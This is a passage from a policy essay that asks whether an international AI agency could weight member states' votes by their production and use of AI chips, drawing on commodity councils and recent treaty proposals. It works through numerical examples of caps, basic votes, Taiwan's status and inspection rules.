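Old data would cause as much trouble as the averaging. The coffee votes for 2025/26 use trade figures up to December 2024 and apply until the end of September 2026, 21 months later. At one doubling every seven months, AI chip output would grow eightfold in that time. The date on which a chip counts as output also matters. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. At the same growth rate, output would rise by more than 40 per cent in those 16 weeks, and a newcomer would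 gain votes sooner if the council counted dies when they left the fab.

### Yearly output and the installed stock

Yearly output is the number of chips producers make in a year. The installed stock is the number of chips still in use, whenever they were made. In the doubling example, output in the final year is 8 units, but if every chip lasts four years, the stock is 15 units.

Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts between three and six years. While output is doubling each year, the exact lifetime makes little difference to the stock because few chips are old. A three-year life gives a stock of 14 units, and a six-year life gives just under 16. If output stayed at 8 units a year, a four-year life would eventually give a stock of 32, and a six-year life would give 48.

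The Decoder reported a stock of AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. By May the figure was around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Votes based on this stock would resemble the resource votes in the timber agreements, except that the stock doubles within a year, much faster than a forest changes.

The stock is also in different countries from the fabs. Suppose the newcomer exports all 4 units it makes. It then has half the year's output and no stock. A country with no fabs could buy those chips and use them for years, even if the newcomer stopped selling to it. A country's output therefore measures its ability to supply more chips, but not its ability to train and run AI systems now, which depends on its stock.

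An agency that wanted to limit AI development would have to track both new and existing AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments do both. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. To find existing chips, the paper suggests combining company reports, intelligence, inspections and records of electricity use.

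Even a complete list of installed chips would not settle which country should get the votes. Epoch AI tracks the sales, owners and users of chips separately (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). If an American company owned chips in a Malaysian data centre and rented them to a Japanese developer, the United States, Malaysia and Japan could each claim the votes for them.

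## Would a council of chip producers and chip users suit an AI agency?

Published plans for an AI agency mostly avoid the question of which country should get credit for a chip, because they base votes on something else. A search of arXiv preprints found no plan that divides votes by chip output, though one may have appeared elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several international proposals for controlling AI through its hardware and describes them as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. It has sections on risk thresholds, audits, verification and incentives to join, but none on how members would vote.

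### Votes for money and votes for seats

The most detailed voting plan is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It describes a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Governments would vote in proportion to their equity in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree not to train the most advanced models themselves, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies, which would get no votes. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

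Half of the 10 per cent would go to countries in equal shares, much like basic votes. If 150 countries qualified, each would get about 0.03 per cent, or a third of a vote out of 1,000.

Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are founders because of their place in the chip supply chain, but the amount they supply does not affect their votes. A major decision, such as releasing a model, needs the agreement of six founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, so the four chip suppliers could block it if they acted together.

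Without that condition, the United States might be able to take major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52 per cent would give it just over two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty attached to the note omits the founders' condition, perhaps by accident.

A draft treaty for an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which would restrict AI development rather than carry it out, would give each of the 15 members of its Executive Council one vote. The members would be the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If all 15 voted, eight could approve a challenge inspection, which a country requests when it suspects another of cheating. The United States and China would always have seats, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to win election and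 would get no extra votes for their chip industries.

Scher and colleagues would start with a council of only the United States and China, each with a veto. They expect it might later admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development", which could include chip suppliers. A seat with a veto would be worth far more to the Netherlands than any votes a formula could give it.

Two other plans do not settle on a voting rule. For a joint project led by the United States, Belfield considers consensus, one vote per country and votes linked to funding, but thinks the US government would more likely consult its allies and then decide for itself. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. Members could contribute money, computing capacity, data or researchers, but the paper gives no formula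 for turning those contributions into votes.

### What could a commodity council offer?

The best argument for a commodity council is that an AI agency would need the few countries that supply advanced chips, and market-share votes would give them a definite reward for joining. Belfield points out that the main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement to control chip exports could start with very few members. The suppliers would also keep their leverage, because chips go out of date too quickly for buyers to rely on stockpiles. A published formula would let each government work out its votes before joining. Chip users would vote separately, so they could stop the suppliers from using the agency to raise prices or favour their friends.

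It is less clear that suppliers would join for the votes. Belfield attributes their cooperation with American export controls to shared worries about China and to their alliances with the United States. In the tin agreements, extra votes would probably not have brought in the large producers that stayed outside. Suppliers can also pressure other countries by refusing to sell, and Forethought lists this among the threats that could persuade the United States to share control of AI. But refusing to sell costs money, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. A vote would give suppliers some influence without their having to threaten this, though a formula that counted only chips would leave out the Dutch machines used to make them.

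Governments would still have to agree on what belongs in a published formula. An index in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) scores national chip industries by the stock-market value of their companies, with a weight of 0.7, and by their number of fabs, with a weight of 0.3. It takes the square root of market value, which narrows the gap between large and small industries. A country with as many fabs as the leader and a quarter of the leader's market value would score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.65. Without the square root, it would score 0.475. Either version might be adequate for a research index, but governments would fight over the difference if it decided their votes.

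Votes based on financial contributions are easier to calculate, since everyone can agree on how much a country has paid, but they can also go out of date. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) quotes a criticism that the United States has more influence in the World Bank than its current costs justify.

### A price and a limit on AI

A separate vote for each side protected tin buyers because sellers wanted a higher price and buyers a lower one. But a limit on AI could cost both chip producers and chip users money.

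Suppose chipmakers sell 100 chips at $30,000 each, for $3 million. A quota like those in the coffee agreements might cut sales to 90 chips and raise the price to $36,000, bringing in $3.24 million. But if an agency restricted what users could do with the chips, demand would fall. Makers might sell 90 chips at $27,000, for $2.43 million, and users would lose the income they had hoped for from the banned uses. Much of the benefit, a lower risk of disaster, would go to people in countries that neither make chips nor buy many. Governments would also care about their own citizens' safety, so the two blocs might still agree to strict limits. But dividing the votes between makers and users would do nothing to encourage this, and the blocs could easily agree on a limit that was too loose.

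An AI agency might vote most often on a training threshold, the amount of computation above which a developer needs permission or must stop. Like a floor price, this is a single number, and people disagree about it even more. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, while the draft treaty in Forethought's note would require approval only above 10^27, a thousand times as many. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to review it every couple of months, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given result.

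A deadlock would therefore help developers that wanted looser limits. If better methods each year halved the computation needed for a given system, after two years a run at the old threshold could produce a system that would once have needed four times as much. Inflation eroded the tin floor price in a similar way, but that helped one side and hurt the other, whereas chipmakers and chip users could both be content to let the limit weaken.

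### Countries that make and use chips

Each country in the commodity councils belonged to one side. If an AI agency followed the same rule and counted net trade, a country that made 300,000 AI chips a year and installed 500,000 would count as a user of 200,000. A country that made none and bought 200,000 would have the same number of votes. Equal votes are reasonable when members are negotiating over price, but they make little sense when members are deciding what people may do with chips, because the first country would have two and a half times as many new chips under the agency's rules, as well as factories to inspect.

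The agency could instead put a country in both blocs, crediting it with 300,000 chips as a producer and 500,000 as a user. But then the same few governments might control both blocs, and the users' veto would no longer protect anyone from the producers.

The United States would almost certainly dominate the user side of the council. Abecassis and colleagues put its share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. These shares are rough. A chart in the same memo shows only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7, less than a tenth of the world stock that The Decoder reported for January 2026.

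| User bloc, without basic votes | In proportion | Cap of 666 | Cap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 750 | 666 | 400 |
| China | 150 | 200 | 360 |
| European Union | 50 | 67 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 50 | 67 | 120 |

A cap of 400 would stop the United States from passing decisions alone, but it would also more than double China's votes, to 360. China could then block any decision that needed two-thirds of the users' votes. A US government that wanted to restrain China's AI industry would probably not accept that veto. Without a cap, though, China would have little reason to join a bloc that the United States controlled.

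Governments could hold the users' votes even though companies buy most of the chips. Private companies also bought most of the coffee, and governments voted on their behalf. The main difficulty is that a few large technology companies might have so much influence over their governments that they would in effect control the national vote. The equity plan keeps votes with governments, but it could not stop companies from lobbying them.

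### A producer bloc with one dominant member

In this invented example, four countries make all the AI chips. Country A makes 70 per cent, B 15, C 10 and D 5. The table shows how they would share 1,000 votes under different rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 basic votes each, no cap | 691 | 152 | 103 | 54 |
| 5 basic votes each, cap of 666 | 666 | 165 | 111 | 58 |
| 5 basic votes each, cap of 400 | 400 | 298 | 200 | 102 |
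| 5 basic votes each, cap of 300 | 300 | 300 | 265 | 135 |
| 125 basic votes each, no cap | 475 | 200 | 175 | 150 |

Without a cap, A can pass a two-thirds decision by itself. A cap of 666 votes leaves it one vote short, so it needs a partner, but even D's support is enough.

A cap of 400 changes much more. It takes 291 votes from A and nearly doubles B's total. B, C and D now have 600 votes and can pass an ordinary decision against A's wishes, although they make only 30 per cent of the chips. A can still block a two-thirds decision. With a cap of 300 it cannot, because the other three have 700 votes. B also reaches this cap, so it has as many votes as A with less than a quarter of A's output, and the cap determines more of the allocation than the chip figures do.

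Basic votes can restrain A more gently than a cap. If half the votes are shared equally, A has 475, enough to block a two-thirds decision but not to pass anything alone. B gains only 48 votes, compared with 146 under a cap of 400. But the basic votes have to be very large, because five each hardly matter in a bloc of four.

The agency has to keep A as a member, however it restrains A. If A left, the other three would share all 1,000 votes while making less than a third of the chips. The agency could still write rules for A's factories, but it could not inspect those factories. A might reasonably ask for a veto on decisions about chip production, and the others would probably have to agree.

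### Who would hold Taiwan's votes?

Country A most resembles Taiwan, if the formula credits a chip to the place where a fab makes its logic dies. But China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state. Forethought leaves Taiwan off its list of founders so that China can join more easily. Taiwan could buy equity later as an economic area under the name "Chinese Taipei", which would give it votes but no place in the count of founders. The founders chosen for their part in chip supply would then exclude the place that makes most of the advanced dies.

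Leaving Taiwan out is awkward but workable when votes are based on money. It would be much harder if votes were based on chips, because someone would have to decide what happened to the largest share.

- The other producers could divide all the votes among themselves, as the tin producers did when China stayed outside. They would then be voting on chips made mostly by someone else.
- China could hold the votes for Taiwan's output. This would reward China for factories it does not control, and Taiwan would have no reason to let inspectors in.
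- The agency could credit the chips to the designer's country, usually the United States. China might find this as objectionable as a seat for Taiwan, and Taiwan would still have no voice.
- Taiwan could vote as a customs territory, since the European Union's seat in the coffee council shows that a member need not be a state. But the EU's member states agreed to that seat, whereas China would be likely to oppose one for Taiwan.

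The agency could also leave Taiwan's votes unused. If decisions needed a majority of the votes cast, this would be the same as dividing Taiwan's votes among the others. If decisions needed a majority of all 1,000 votes, the bloc could never decide anything, because Taiwan would hold 691 of them.

Scher and colleagues suggest separating inspections from membership. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could cover its chip factories. This seems the most practical arrangement, because nobody would have to settle Taiwan's status first. But Taiwan would take on a producer's obligations without a producer's votes, unlike producers in the commodity agreements. It would have to get something else in return, perhaps guaranteed access to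 the most advanced AI systems.

### Countries with few chips

A country can suffer from a cyberattack or an AI accident without making or buying any AI chips. Under a commodity formula, it would have only its basic votes, if it could join at all.

Basic votes work badly when there are this many small members. Suppose 150 countries join as users and each gets five basic votes. That uses up 750 of the bloc's 1,000 votes, and a country with 75 per cent of the computing capacity gets 5 + 250 × 0.75, or about 193, so the small countries control the users' side. If the treaty instead limited basic votes to 150 in total, as the Sixth Tin Agreement did, each country would get one and the large user would have about 639, leaving the small countries with almost no influence.

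A third chamber could avoid this. Chip producers, chip users and all member countries would vote separately, with one vote per country in the last chamber. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, has a similar system. According to Forethought's overview, some decisions of its council need two-thirds of all the votes and a majority in each of several chambers. The overview also says that the United States did not join because developing countries would not agree to weighted voting. But the overview draws partly on conversations with language models, so it is weak evidence for why the United States stayed out. Even so, it would be hard to persuade Washington to accept a chamber in which 76 small countries could block the United States.

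A veto would also be of limited use to the small countries, because it would let them stop the agency from raising the training threshold but not make it lower the threshold as AI methods improved. For that, the treaty would need a different default, such as halving the threshold every year unless all three chambers voted to keep it. The small countries could then get tighter limits by withholding their votes. The 1980 cocoa agreement used automatic changes of this kind for prices. Large chip users would probably demand a limit on how far the threshold could fall, and might refuse to join even with one.

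### Inspections, technical rules and budgets

The commodity councils collected statistics and could punish members that exceeded their quotas, but an AI agency would also have to decide when to inspect a powerful member against its will. If inspections needed two-thirds of the producers' votes, country A could block an inspection of its own factories under every rule in the table except the cap of 300. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, the council approves challenge inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently also veto an inspection of itself, though each would keep using its own intelligence services to check on the other.

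The agency could bar a member from voting on its own inspection. But then A's competitors, who might want its trade secrets, would decide whether inspectors entered its factories. It would be safer to let independent inspectors choose the sites, or to give the decision to a council with equal votes, like the one in the ISIA draft. Governments may resist either. A study of about 300 international organisations, cited in Forethought's overview, found that those dealing with security were more likely to require unanimity.

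Market-share votes would be more useful for narrower decisions about the chip supply. Belfield's proposed register of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A committee of chip-producing and chip-using countries could decide what the reports contained, how chips carried their serial numbers and how quickly companies had to report a sale. These countries would have the relevant expertise and bear most of the cost. But the committee should not define the unit of computing power if that unit also determined its members' votes.

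Even this committee could not safely have a veto over who may buy chips. Belfield wants exporters to refuse advanced chips to countries that do not meet the agency's safety standards, and thinks large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object. Unlike the coffee importers, who agreed to enforce limits on exporters, these buyers would be voting on limits on themselves. If they and their allies held enough of the users' votes, they could block the standards.

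Chip shares could also help divide the agency's costs. If producers and users each paid half of a $100 million budget, a user with 750 of its side's 1,000 votes would pay $37.5 million. Capping its votes at 400 would cut that to $20 million, so it would be better to base payments on uncapped shares, as the 2022 coffee agreement does with trade. An agency that ran its own data centres might also borrow heavily, so its treaty would have to specify whether members were liable for its debts, which the last tin treaty failed to do.

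Whoever controls the budget can in effect control the inspections. A large chip producer that could not veto a visit to its factories might still refuse to approve the inspectors' salaries. The treaty could prevent this by automatically renewing the previous year's budget whenever the two sides failed to agree on a new one.
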